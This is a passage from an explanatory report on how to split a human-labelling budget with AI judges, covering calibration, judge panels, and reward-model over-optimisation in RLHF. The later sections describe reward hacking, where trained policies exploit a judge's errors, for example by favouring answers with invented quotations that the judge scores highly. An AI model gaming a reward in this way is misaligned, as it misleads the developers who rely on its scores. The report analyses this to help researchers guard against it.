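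The table in the previous section is based on people passing only half of the answers, so its value for a judge with 90% agreement is higher than this. If a judge is right about 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, its factor is at most 2.8 for a model that scores 50%, 1.6 for one that scores 90%, and 1.14 for one that scores 98%. When bad answers are rare, most of the answers that the judge fails are good ones.

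### Agreement is a poor guide to savings

The table shows four judges of the model that scores 90%. Each judge makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, so all four have an agreement rate of 90%.

| The judge's mistakes | Pass rate according to the judge | Average of accuracy on good answers and on bad ones | Highest possible label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 100 good answers | 80% | 94% | 1.80 |
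| Fails 90 good answers, passes 10 bad ones | 82% | 90% | 1.64 |
| Fails 50 good answers, passes 50 bad ones | 90% | 72% | 1.25 |
| Passes 100 bad answers | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |

The judge in the first row saves the most even though it is ten points too harsh, while the judge in the third row has no bias and saves little. This is because human checks can remove a bias but can't make verdicts more informative. An extreme case is a "judge" that passes a random 99% of answers from a model that is right 99% of the time. It has no bias and an agreement rate of 98%, yet its K is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that useless judges of this kind exist at every agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%. They suggest looking at the average in the third column instead, which limits K from above and below.

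A developer who skips the human checks can't rely on high agreement between the judge and human labels. A judge that agrees with humans 90% of the time can still have a bias of up to ten points in either direction. If the bias differs between models, uncorrected scores may rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores are more than 20 points apart, and leading models often differ by only one or two points.

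Using a weaker model to judge better ones can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. With the judge's answers as the answer key, A loses marks on the five questions where it is right and the judge is wrong, so it scores 95. B loses 15 marks for the same reason and scores 85. Human checks would correct this, but a judge like this one, which is right only where the better models are also right, cannot have a label-saving factor above 1.125.

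Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but they tend to make similar mistakes. Using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU changed the ranking of the ten leading models a great deal, even though 79% of those answers were correct. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, barely changed the ranking.

### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated 1/(1 − K) for real judges, the factor by which unlimited free AI labels would cut the need for human labels. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model under test. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert verdicts, GPT-4's factor came close to two for some of the six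 models but never passed it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest.

All of these models are long out of date, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test, so better judges don't help if the models they grade have improved as much. Dorner and colleagues report that when other groups measured savings with earlier versions of prediction-powered inference, the gains in effective sample size were rarely above 50% and always below 100%.

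### Getting past a factor of two

The theorem compares how often the judge is right about an answer with how often the model is right about the question. This comparison makes most sense when judging is about as hard as answering. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and that a developer may have plenty of data for training a specialised judge. They show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. If the model scores 80% and the judge agrees with people 95% of the time, ε is a quarter and the limit is eight. But even if that judge's mistakes fell in the most helpful pattern, the factor would be only four, and the advantage shrinks as the model improves.

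A judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of two to this case, but only for prediction-powered inference. On MMLU, using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer always saved more labels than using its single choice. But the savings factor stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two slightly weaker models. The factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

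Their first theorem doesn't cover methods that use other information about each answer, such as its subject. Suppose half of the answers are code, where the judge is right 90% of the time, and half are legal advice, where it does no better than chance. If people pass half of the answers in each subject, the pooled K is 0.16 and the factor is 1.19. A developer who uses the judge only on code can reach 1.47. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) uses the labelled data to estimate where the judge is informative and ignores its verdicts elsewhere. In the paper's motivating example, the overall correlation is zero because the judge's scores rise with the true values in one region and fall as they rise in the other. Using the scores from only one region still makes the estimate more precise.

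The limit of two also applies within each subject, as long as the judge is no better than the model on that subject. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU's 57 subjects. No subject exceeded the limit when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but six did when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

Targeted checks are a bigger exception. Dorner and colleagues say that their results assume random checks and that they expect cleverer sampling to do somewhat better, but their test only divided questions by subject. A developer could instead divide answers by the judge's verdict. The judge in the second row of the table passes 820 answers, of which ten are bad, and fails 180, of which half are good. With 200 random human labels and no judge, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts lowers it to about 1.7. If people instead check 100 of the answers the judge passed and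 100 of those it failed, and the developer weights each group by its size, the standard error is about 1.3. The label-saving factor is then 2.8, although the judge is no better than the model. An even split is best for these error rates. A developer would first have to estimate the rates from a pilot, but an approximate split would still help.

### What 32 judges are worth

Adding judges can raise K if they make different mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 language models on three sets of 1,000 questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, so the researchers could compare the split in the models' answers with the split in people's answers.

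The paper's main measure converts the panel's error into the number of randomly chosen people who would give the same error on average. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers. Estimating those shares from one random person gives an average squared error of 0.54, summed over the three answers, and estimating them from m people gives 0.54/m. A panel that splits 29, 3 and 0 has a squared error of about 0.146, so it is worth 0.54/0.146, or about 3.7 people.

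By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. On a fourth task, rating whether online comments were toxic, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.5. These panels still save money at the running case's prices, since 32 AI labels cost $1.60 and 2.3 human labels cost $11.50. But enlarging the panel adds little precision. Li and colleagues project that doubling it to 64 would add at most about 0.1 of a person, and that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

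The reason is that the judges' errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, averaging 32 judges would leave about 3% of their variation, but it left 34% to 44%. Some of this is because language models tend to give the most popular answer where people would split. In the 60–30–10 example, 32 judges that all picked the most popular answer would be worth only 2.1 people, though this understates their value if the developer only wants to know what most people think. However, the judges also shared mistakes about which answer was most popular. Even when judges were scored only on whether they matched that answer, the panel was worth about two independent votes.

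Choosing judges for their differences helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The best swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The models they removed ranked among the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same questions, so the small gains in accuracy may partly be luck. A developer would also need human labels to find the right swaps.

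### When people disagree with each other

Even a judge that estimates exactly what share of people prefer each answer can't predict for certain which answer the next person will pick. Suppose people split 75–25 on every pair, favouring the first answer on half of the pairs and the second on the other half. The variance of a human label over the whole set is 0.25. After accounting for a perfect judge's predictions, the remaining variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The label-saving factor therefore can't exceed 0.25 / 0.1875, or about 1.33, however much the judge improves.

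If people's choices are evenly divided over the whole set, the highest factor any judge can reach with random checks depends only on a, the rate at which two people agree on the same pair:

$$\frac{1}{2(1-a)}$$

HH-RLHF's labellers agree about 63% of the time, which gives a limit of 1.35. For the comparisons that two authors checked for Banerjee and colleagues, the limits would be 2.5 on helpfulness and 1.25 on summaries, but each is based on only 50 pairs.

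The AI judge in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* matched 68% of people's individual choices. If its mistakes favour neither side, K is 0.13, and 2,000 human labels combined with the judge are as informative as about 2,300 human labels alone. Where people split 75–25, even a perfect judge would match only 75% of individual choices, so 68% agreement doesn't necessarily mean the judge is poor.

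An AI judge correlates more closely with the result of several human votes per pair than with a single vote, but spending the same money on single votes for more pairs gives an estimate at least as precise. Dorner and colleagues labeled each MT-Bench pair by the majority of its available expert votes and dropped ties, so the savings over single expert labels may be smaller than they found.

### Judging research proposals

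Agreement is lower still when experts judge work that nobody can mark right or wrong. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI judges could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each researcher scored proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

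At first, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. At that rate, the formula above limits any judge's factor to about 1.06. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, but agreement was 68% on judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two items at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would match those labels 77% of the time.

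The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them. No other tested model was clearly better than chance. With 60% agreement and no preference for either side, K is 0.04, so a developer with 2,000 expert labels would gain the equivalent of about 80 more. The test is small, so Fable 5's true rate could be ten percentage points higher or lower. Some failures look fixable. Fable 5 matched only 48% when it reasoned briefly. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 affected pairs.

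A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 could not search the web. This is a fair reason not to treat the 77% as a limit on expert judgment. More time might raise agreement among the researchers, and between them and the models, but it would also make each label much more expensive at expert rates.

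Models may be good at research even if they seldom agree with researchers. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and design more. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score on each task with less than half the computing time. These scores came from the experiments and didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Baig and colleagues had no such measure of which proposals were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers for good reasons would also have scored badly.

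### When more than one label is right

Some disagreement comes from the way developers ask for labels. A person who must label a sarcastic remark either "toxic" or "not toxic" may find both labels reasonable and pick one out of habit. Suppose everyone feels this way about a remark, and 80% pick "not toxic". A judge that answers "toxic" then disagrees with 80% of people's labels, although all of them would have accepted its answer. A thousand more labels would give the same 80–20 split.

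Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate forced choices, where a rater must pick one of several reasonable answers, from careless mistakes and from real differences in how people read the instructions. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected in the usual way, by comparison with a single human label per item, performed 34% worse than the judge selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. They warn that prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because its corrections treat each forced choice as the truth.

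The developer must also decide what to measure. If 30% of people find each of 100 answers toxic, the average share of toxic votes is 30%, but the share of answers that most people find toxic is zero. One label per answer is enough to estimate the average, but it can't distinguish this case from one where everybody finds 30 of the answers toxic and nobody finds the other 70 toxic. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs several labels each on some of the answers. If both verdicts can be reasonable, Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people select both or adding a "maybe" option.

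## If a judge already exists, should labels tune it, calibrate it or test it?

A developer can now get a capable AI judge without buying any human labels. In the rubric experiment described earlier, an ordinary Qwen model with no rubric did as well as a specially trained reward model. Human labels can still help, but the developer has to divide them between choosing a judge, fitting a correction to its scores and testing the result.

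Some improvements need very few labels. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what three judges saw on seven benchmarks. What they saw mattered more than which judge did the grading, even though their prices differed 10- to 17-fold. A judge that can't see the document behind a summary will miss invented facts however well a developer tunes it. It makes sense to check what the judge sees before using labels to compare expensive models.

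### Correcting a judge's scores

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match people's verdicts. People should pass about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of passing. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge has given each answer one of four probabilities.

| Judge's probability of a pass | Answers labelled | Answers people passed | Corrected probability |
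|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 75% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The judge's probabilities average 72.5%, but people passed only 60% of the answers. From now on, the developer can read the judge's 95% as 80%. This correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't fix cases where the judge ranks a bad answer above a good one. It does help the developer estimate a pass rate or decide which answers are doubtful enough to send to people.

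Corrections can also raise accuracy when a judge gives grades, for example by turning its 4s into 3s if people usually give those answers a 3. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested this with 20 to 320 human labels. Both its own statistical correction and ordinary logistic regression were more accurate and better calibrated than the judges' raw output.

### Why the tuning labels can't certify the judge

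Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, count all the human labels a developer needs before putting a panel of judges to work:

$$n_H = n_S + n_M + n_V$$

A developer uses the n_S selection labels to narrow down which judges to consider, the n_M calibration labels to fit a correction for each candidate panel, and the n_V validation labels to decide which finished candidate to use. A suggested rule of thumb is a ratio of 1:2:1. In the running case, $2,000 would buy 100 selection, 200 calibration and 100 validation labels. A developer with only one candidate needs no selection labels.

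Even the validation labels overstate how often the winning prompt agrees with people. Suppose a developer tests 20 judge prompts on 100 labels, and each prompt would agree with people 75% of the time in the long run. Each measured agreement rate has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average, but it will average 75% on new labels. Prompts for the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the real gap would be smaller, but the developer can't tell how much smaller without new labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep a separate set of test labels that they don't use to make any choices.

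The number of validation labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. In Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, the possible loss from picking the wrong one of C candidates grows with √(log C / n_V), where n_V is the number of validation labels. Going from 20 candidates to 400 doubles log C, so keeping the same guarantee takes twice as many labels.

Two recent projects split their labels between tuning a judge and testing it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 540 human labels and held back another 108. It then used both samples to choose among five judges, so the chosen judge's score on the 108 may also be slightly inflated. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had only 30 labelled samples. It put 20 in the judge's prompt as examples and tested on the other ten, where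 alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Separating the labels was right, but ten samples are too few to distinguish a gain of that size from luck.

### Weighted scores and full tables of votes

When several judges grade the same pair of answers, a developer can give each judge a weight and add up the votes, or look up the exact combination of votes in a larger version of the correction table. If seven judges can each answer A, B or "tie", the table has to cover 2,187 (3⁷) possible combinations, while the weighted score needs only about eight fitted numbers.

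The table can express things that a weighted score can't. Suppose one judge checks facts and another detects jokes. A "false" verdict from the fact-checker should count against a serious answer but not against a joke, so the meaning of one vote depends on the other. But the table needs enough human labels for every combination that matters. Zhu and colleagues estimate the probability that people prefer A, for each combination, as

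$$\frac{\text{labels for A} + 0.5\,\bar y}{\text{all labels} + 0.5}$$

where ȳ is the overall share of calibration labels for A. If ȳ is 50% and a combination has a single label, for A, the estimate is 1.25/1.5, or 83%. That is a lot of confidence to take from one person's choice. A combination with no labels gets 50%.

They compared the two approaches with seven judges on four benchmarks, using between 20 and 800 calibration labels. Simple scores had the lower average squared error in 16 of 20 cases, and the difference was clear in 11 of those. With 300 calibration labels on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the errors were 0.186 for simple scores and 0.203 for tables. With 400 labels on real users' votes from Chatbot Arena, they were 0.2324 and 0.2331, so the choice hardly mattered. Neither method did much better than always predicting 50%, which would give an error of 0.25.

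Adding judges to a table can make it worse than using one judge. On the Arena votes, the table for all seven judges had an error of 0.245, compared with 0.234 for the best single judge. Using the validation labels to choose a smaller set of judges reduced the table's error to 0.233.

These label counts leave out the selection and validation labels. The smallest test on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, used 50 labels for calibration, 300 for selection and 300 for validation. At $5 each, the 650 labels would cost $3,250. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a developer can do with 50 labels in total.

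Tables performed best when Zhu and colleagues created data in which the right verdict depended on the combination of six judges' votes. With 16 calibration labels, 77% of test items had a combination missing from the table. With 512 labels, none did, and the squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels increased. On the real benchmarks, adding terms for pairs of judges barely improved the weighted scores, so strong interactions of this kind seem uncommon there.

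### Should weak judges stay in the panel?

Developers often keep only the judges that agree most with people. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared this with keeping whole panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks with known answers. Each judge's weight was roughly ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is its accuracy on the calibration labels. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 50% of the time gets zero. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. A final correction then reduced the panel's overconfidence.

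Before that correction, the five most accurate judges together were right 79.3% of the time on JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs with objectively correct answers, compared with 73.9% for all 38. After it, the whole panel gave better probabilities than the top five. Li measured this by log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the right answer and is therefore high for confident mistakes. Keeping only the top five raised the loss by 19% to 31% on three benchmarks and by 123% on the fourth. On RewardBench, the whole panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300. The exception was LLMBar, where the ten most accurate judges did about as well as all 53.

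The reported losses are hard to believe, though. Favouring the wrong answer gives a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so a panel that is wrong on 20% of items must have an average loss of at least 0.14. Li reports 0.016 for the calibrated JudgeBench panel, which would require it to be right about 98% of the time. Rescaling probabilities rarely changes which answer a panel favours, so it is unclear how calibration could raise accuracy that far from 74%. Theory gives some support for the direction of the result, because an ideal calibrator can ignore a useless judge and so never does worse for having it, but the percentages need confirmation.

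Extra judges also cost money. In the running case, using 75 labels instead of 300 would save $1,125. But the RewardBench panel has 104 judges, and at 5 cents each, the 99 outside the top five would add $4.95 per item, which would use up the saving after about 230 items. A developer could have a person label each item for about the same price, $5. Many of the panel's members are reward models, though, which can be much cheaper to run than prompted judges.

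Li's result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues'. A large panel needs few labels when each judge adds only one weight, but in a table each added judge multiplies the number of possible combinations. But the judges' shared mistakes limit how much extra judges can add. When Li kept only the best judge from each of nine model families on JudgeBench, the loss was 0.0185, not much higher than the 0.0157 with all 38 judges.

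### When human votes should change the judges' consensus

A panel of judges can reach the wrong consensus even when the judges are weighted correctly. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) study this problem for rankings of AI models. They estimate and remove each judge's bias toward the answer shown first, then combine the judges' preferences into one consensus score per model.

With 20 models, a ranking from human votes alone has to estimate 19 score gaps. If the developer trusts the consensus, the human votes have to settle only one number, which is how strongly people's preferences follow it. For N models and n human comparisons, Cai and colleagues show that the expected excess log loss is approximately

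$$\frac{N-1}{2n} \;\text{ with human votes alone, and }\; \Delta + \frac{1}{2n} \;\text{ with the fixed consensus.}$$

Δ is the error that remains because people's preferences differ from the consensus, and more human votes don't reduce it. With 20 models, 200 comparisons and a Δ of 0.01, the loss is 0.013 if we trust the consensus and 0.048 if we don't. The two methods break even at 900 comparisons, or $4,500 in the running case. Beyond that, trusting the consensus gives the larger loss.

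Since a developer doesn't know Δ, Cai and colleagues use the human votes to adjust the consensus. They set the balance between the two by estimating how well each version of the adjusted consensus would predict a human vote left out of the fit, so this step needs no separate validation labels.

They tested the method on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, with 21 AI judges. Below 800 human comparisons, the ranking from human votes alone sometimes failed, for example when a model won every comparison, which makes its best-fitting score infinite. With all the judges' verdicts, both the fixed and the adjusted consensus agreed well with held-out human rankings, even on small budgets. With only 2,000 AI verdicts, the fixed consensus hardly improved as human votes were added, while the adjusted one kept improving. But 2,000 AI verdicts cost only $100 in the running case, so a developer should probably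 buy more of them before using human labels to repair a noisy consensus, and save the human labels for biases that the judges share.

A simpler method did nearly as well once there were enough votes. It ranks the models from human votes, then uses that ranking to rescale the judges' consensus. Compared with human votes alone, it raised Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, by 0.017 to 0.056. With 20 models, that means it put about two to five more of the 190 pairs of models in the right order. It was never more than about one pair behind the adjusted consensus.

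### Fine-tuning a judge or changing its prompt

No study seems to have directly compared fine-tuning a judge with improving its prompt using the same small number of labels. The closest evidence is from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026). In *JudgeProfile*, they compared fine-tuning with a method that leaves the judge unchanged. They asked each judge which of two answers was better on each of 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail, and used reference labels to learn how much each quality should count.

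This works because judges often see the same differences between answers but weigh them differently. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the individual qualities. In one example, all 19 judges agreed on which of two home-workout plans was more specific, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better.

The table shows agreement with reference labels on pairs the judges had not seen. The labels came from 17 sources, so 256 per source is 4,352 in total. Some were human preferences, and others came from AI systems or benchmark answers.

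| Method and labels per source | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting, 32 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Reweighting, 256 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting, all | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning, all | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

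With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat fine-tuning for all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. With the full training set of about 37,500 labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. The claim in the paper's summary that reweighting outperforms fine-tuning therefore holds only when labels are scarce. With only 32 labels per source, though, reweighting did not usefully improve the two largest judges.

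For a developer with one task, 256 labels would cost $1,280. Running the judge may cost more, because asking about 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 calls per pair. At 5 cents a call, that is $8.70 per pair, compared with $5 for a human label. A version with six qualities needs 12 calls. Cao and colleagues compared reweighting these six qualities with listing them as a rubric in a prompt. Reweighting was more accurate for three judges and 0.07 percentage points less accurate for the fourth. But both methods used the full training set to pick the six qualities, so this doesn't show which is better on a small budget.

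Prompting has had mixed results with few labels. In the earlier rubric experiment, a rubric learned from labelled pairs helped the Qwen judge slightly, but putting labelled pairs in its prompt made it less accurate. Examples in the prompt also did poorly in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, while statistical corrections worked. So with a few hundred labels, the evidence is better for fitting a small correction than for fine-tuning the judge or filling its prompt with examples. Developers can still use labels to compare prompts, and *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) recommends agreement with human labels as the more efficient way to tell judges apart.

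### Choosing which texts to use for the test

A developer normally tests a judge on a random sample, but a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other AI models to find a more representative one. They have the judge and several other models score every text in the collection, and calculate how closely the judge's scores correlate with the others'. They then draw 20 random samples and have people label only the one in which this correlation is closest to its value for the whole collection.

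With budgets of 5 to 50 human labels, this reduced the average error in estimating the judge's correlation with people by 18.7%. It needed 32.5% fewer labels to match the accuracy of random samples. In a medical example, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50 random ones. Avoiding the other 25 would save $1,041.67 if each took an expert five minutes at $500 an hour, or $125 at the running case's $5 a label.

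The benefit is less dependable than these averages suggest. Averaged over repeated trials, the method had a lower error than random sampling in 84% of settings, but it had a lower error in only 54% of individual trials, and in about half of those with 50 labels. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding unusually bad samples. The method also assumes that a sample that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models will be typical of its agreement with people. If all the models misread the same kind of text, the sample could contain too few of those texts without anyone noticing. The usual confidence intervals don't apply, since they assume a random sample.

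### Reusing a calibration set

Labels that calibrate a judge on one model's answers can sometimes serve for other models too. Landesberg and Narayan used one calibration set to compare five versions of a chatbot. GPT-5, rather than people, again supplied the careful labels. There were only 5% as many careful labels as prompts, yet the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of carefully labelling every answer.

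The square-root law justifies a larger calibration set when more models share it. Suppose a developer buys 400 calibration labels at $5 each. The $2,000 total comes to $200 per model if ten models share the set. But each new model also needs its own check. At 50 labels per model, checking ten models costs $2,500, more than the calibration set.

Small checks can also miss large errors. If people pass half of the answers and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time, the difference between the corrected scores and individual human labels has a standard deviation of about 0.3. A 50-label check then has an 80% chance of detecting an error in the pass rate only if the error is at least 12 percentage points. A 200-label check can detect an error of six points with the same probability. But with 200 labels on each model, the developer could combine them with the judge's scores and estimate the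 pass rate without reusing the old correction, with a standard error of about two points. Reusing the correction therefore saves the most labels when the developer can tolerate an error of several points, or when new models change so little that the old correction is likely to hold.

Applying corrections to a different task is riskier. In a preliminary test, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to others. The corrections improved on the raw judge, but the paper's own method had an average error of 0.850, compared with 0.473 when the labels came from the same benchmark. A standard calibration method transferred better, with an error of 0.732.

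The judged answers can also change gradually, as users ask about new subjects or the developer updates the model. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating the check for each new period or group of users. If the check fails, the developer should recalibrate with new labels or stop reporting absolute scores for those answers.

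## Does the best split change once a model is trained against the judge?

The best split does change, because training changes the answers that the judge has to grade. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an invented quotation, and the judge gives those answers its highest scores. If the developer uses best-of-n sampling, drawing 100 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, about 63% of the kept answers will contain an invented quotation, because that is the chance that at least one of the 100 does. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring answers more common.

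An error rate measured before training therefore goes out of date, and so does any budget split based on it. In the earlier table for the running case, raising the judge's error rate from 10% to 20% increased the best share of answers to check from 8% to 20%, with the judge's verdicts taken at face value.

### How much training the labels can support

Researchers use the term over-optimisation when a judge's scores keep rising but people would say that the answers are getting worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a reward model of six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and had the large one score the results. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose at first and then fell. The curves had simple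 shapes:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. α sets how quickly the true score rises early on, and β sets how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest true score, 1.25, at a distance of 2.5. At a distance of 5, the gain is zero. Halving β doubles both the highest score and the distance at which it occurs.

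Gao and colleagues found that more labels led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped a lot, but going over the same labels four times didn't. The running case's whole budget buys only 2,000 labels, but the 2,000-comparison threshold is probably out of date, since Galatolo and Beloucif's probes, which used newer language models, were useful with 500.

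DPO skips the reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for labels. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller, and used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The highest true score grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns clearly diminish. On the fitted curve, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers the score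 by about a third as much as increasing them from 2,000 to 20,000 would raise it. A developer who holds back half of the labels for later therefore loses fairly little at the start.

Their theory also implies a limit on how far it is worth optimising. The useful KL divergence grows with ln M, so doubling the number of labels raises it by only about 0.7, equivalent to choosing from about twice as many answers in best-of-n sampling. However, all the labels in this experiment were on answers from the starting model. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when a developer chooses new pairs in response to earlier results.

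### Labels before training or during it

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones after that, and the starting model never writes more than 300 words. A reward model that adds a fixed number of points per word will fit people's choices between the starting model's answers well. A policy trained against it will learn to write 2,000 words, and more labels on the starting model's answers won't reveal the error.

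If a reward model can't match people's preferences everywhere, training finds the best approximation for the starting model's answers, which is generally not the best one for later answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can happen even with unlimited labels. New labels on current answers would correct the problem, but collecting labels during training costs more than using one fixed dataset (*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025).

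Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of labelling. In each round, a large reward model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and they then trained a new small reward model and a new policy. With one round, the true score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

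Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked best, but using only the newest 1,000 labels still worked much better than using the 1,000 from the first round. Both sets were the same size, so the gain came from labelling more relevant answers. This is good evidence for labelling current outputs, but it doesn't settle how to spend a fixed budget, because a developer would have paid for 4,000 labels by the fourth round, and Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 labels on the starting model's answers.

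Gao and colleagues had worked out what rounds might be worth. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adding up the rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

The last term is the gain from using rounds. It is 0.69βd for two rounds, 1.39βd for four and 2.08βd for eight. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same, which requires an equally good reward model in every round. A developer who divides 2,000 labels into four rounds has only 500 for the first reward model, so that model will probably have a higher β. The gain at a fixed label count should therefore be smaller than the formula gives, and too many rounds could do harm.

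Two of the experiments on targeted labelling kept the number of labels fixed. Asghari and colleagues found a large gain from labelling current answers, and Yang and colleagues got slightly worse results when they left most of the labelling until the last of three rounds. So it seems sensible to spread labels over training rather than leave most of them to the end.

Late labels may also fail to correct a policy that has already over-optimised against its reward model. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the same policy from round to round, it did not recover from over-optimisation, even with a new reward model. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable method.

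Some methods update a reward model without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old labelled pairs. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write one answer in a pair and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers. But the answers are still the old ones, and if the policy now writes things the original almost never wrote, a few pairs will carry nearly all the weight. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the changing policy's internal activations into the reward model, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to unlabelled current answers. Neither method adds information about what people think of the new answers.

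### A judge that held up during training

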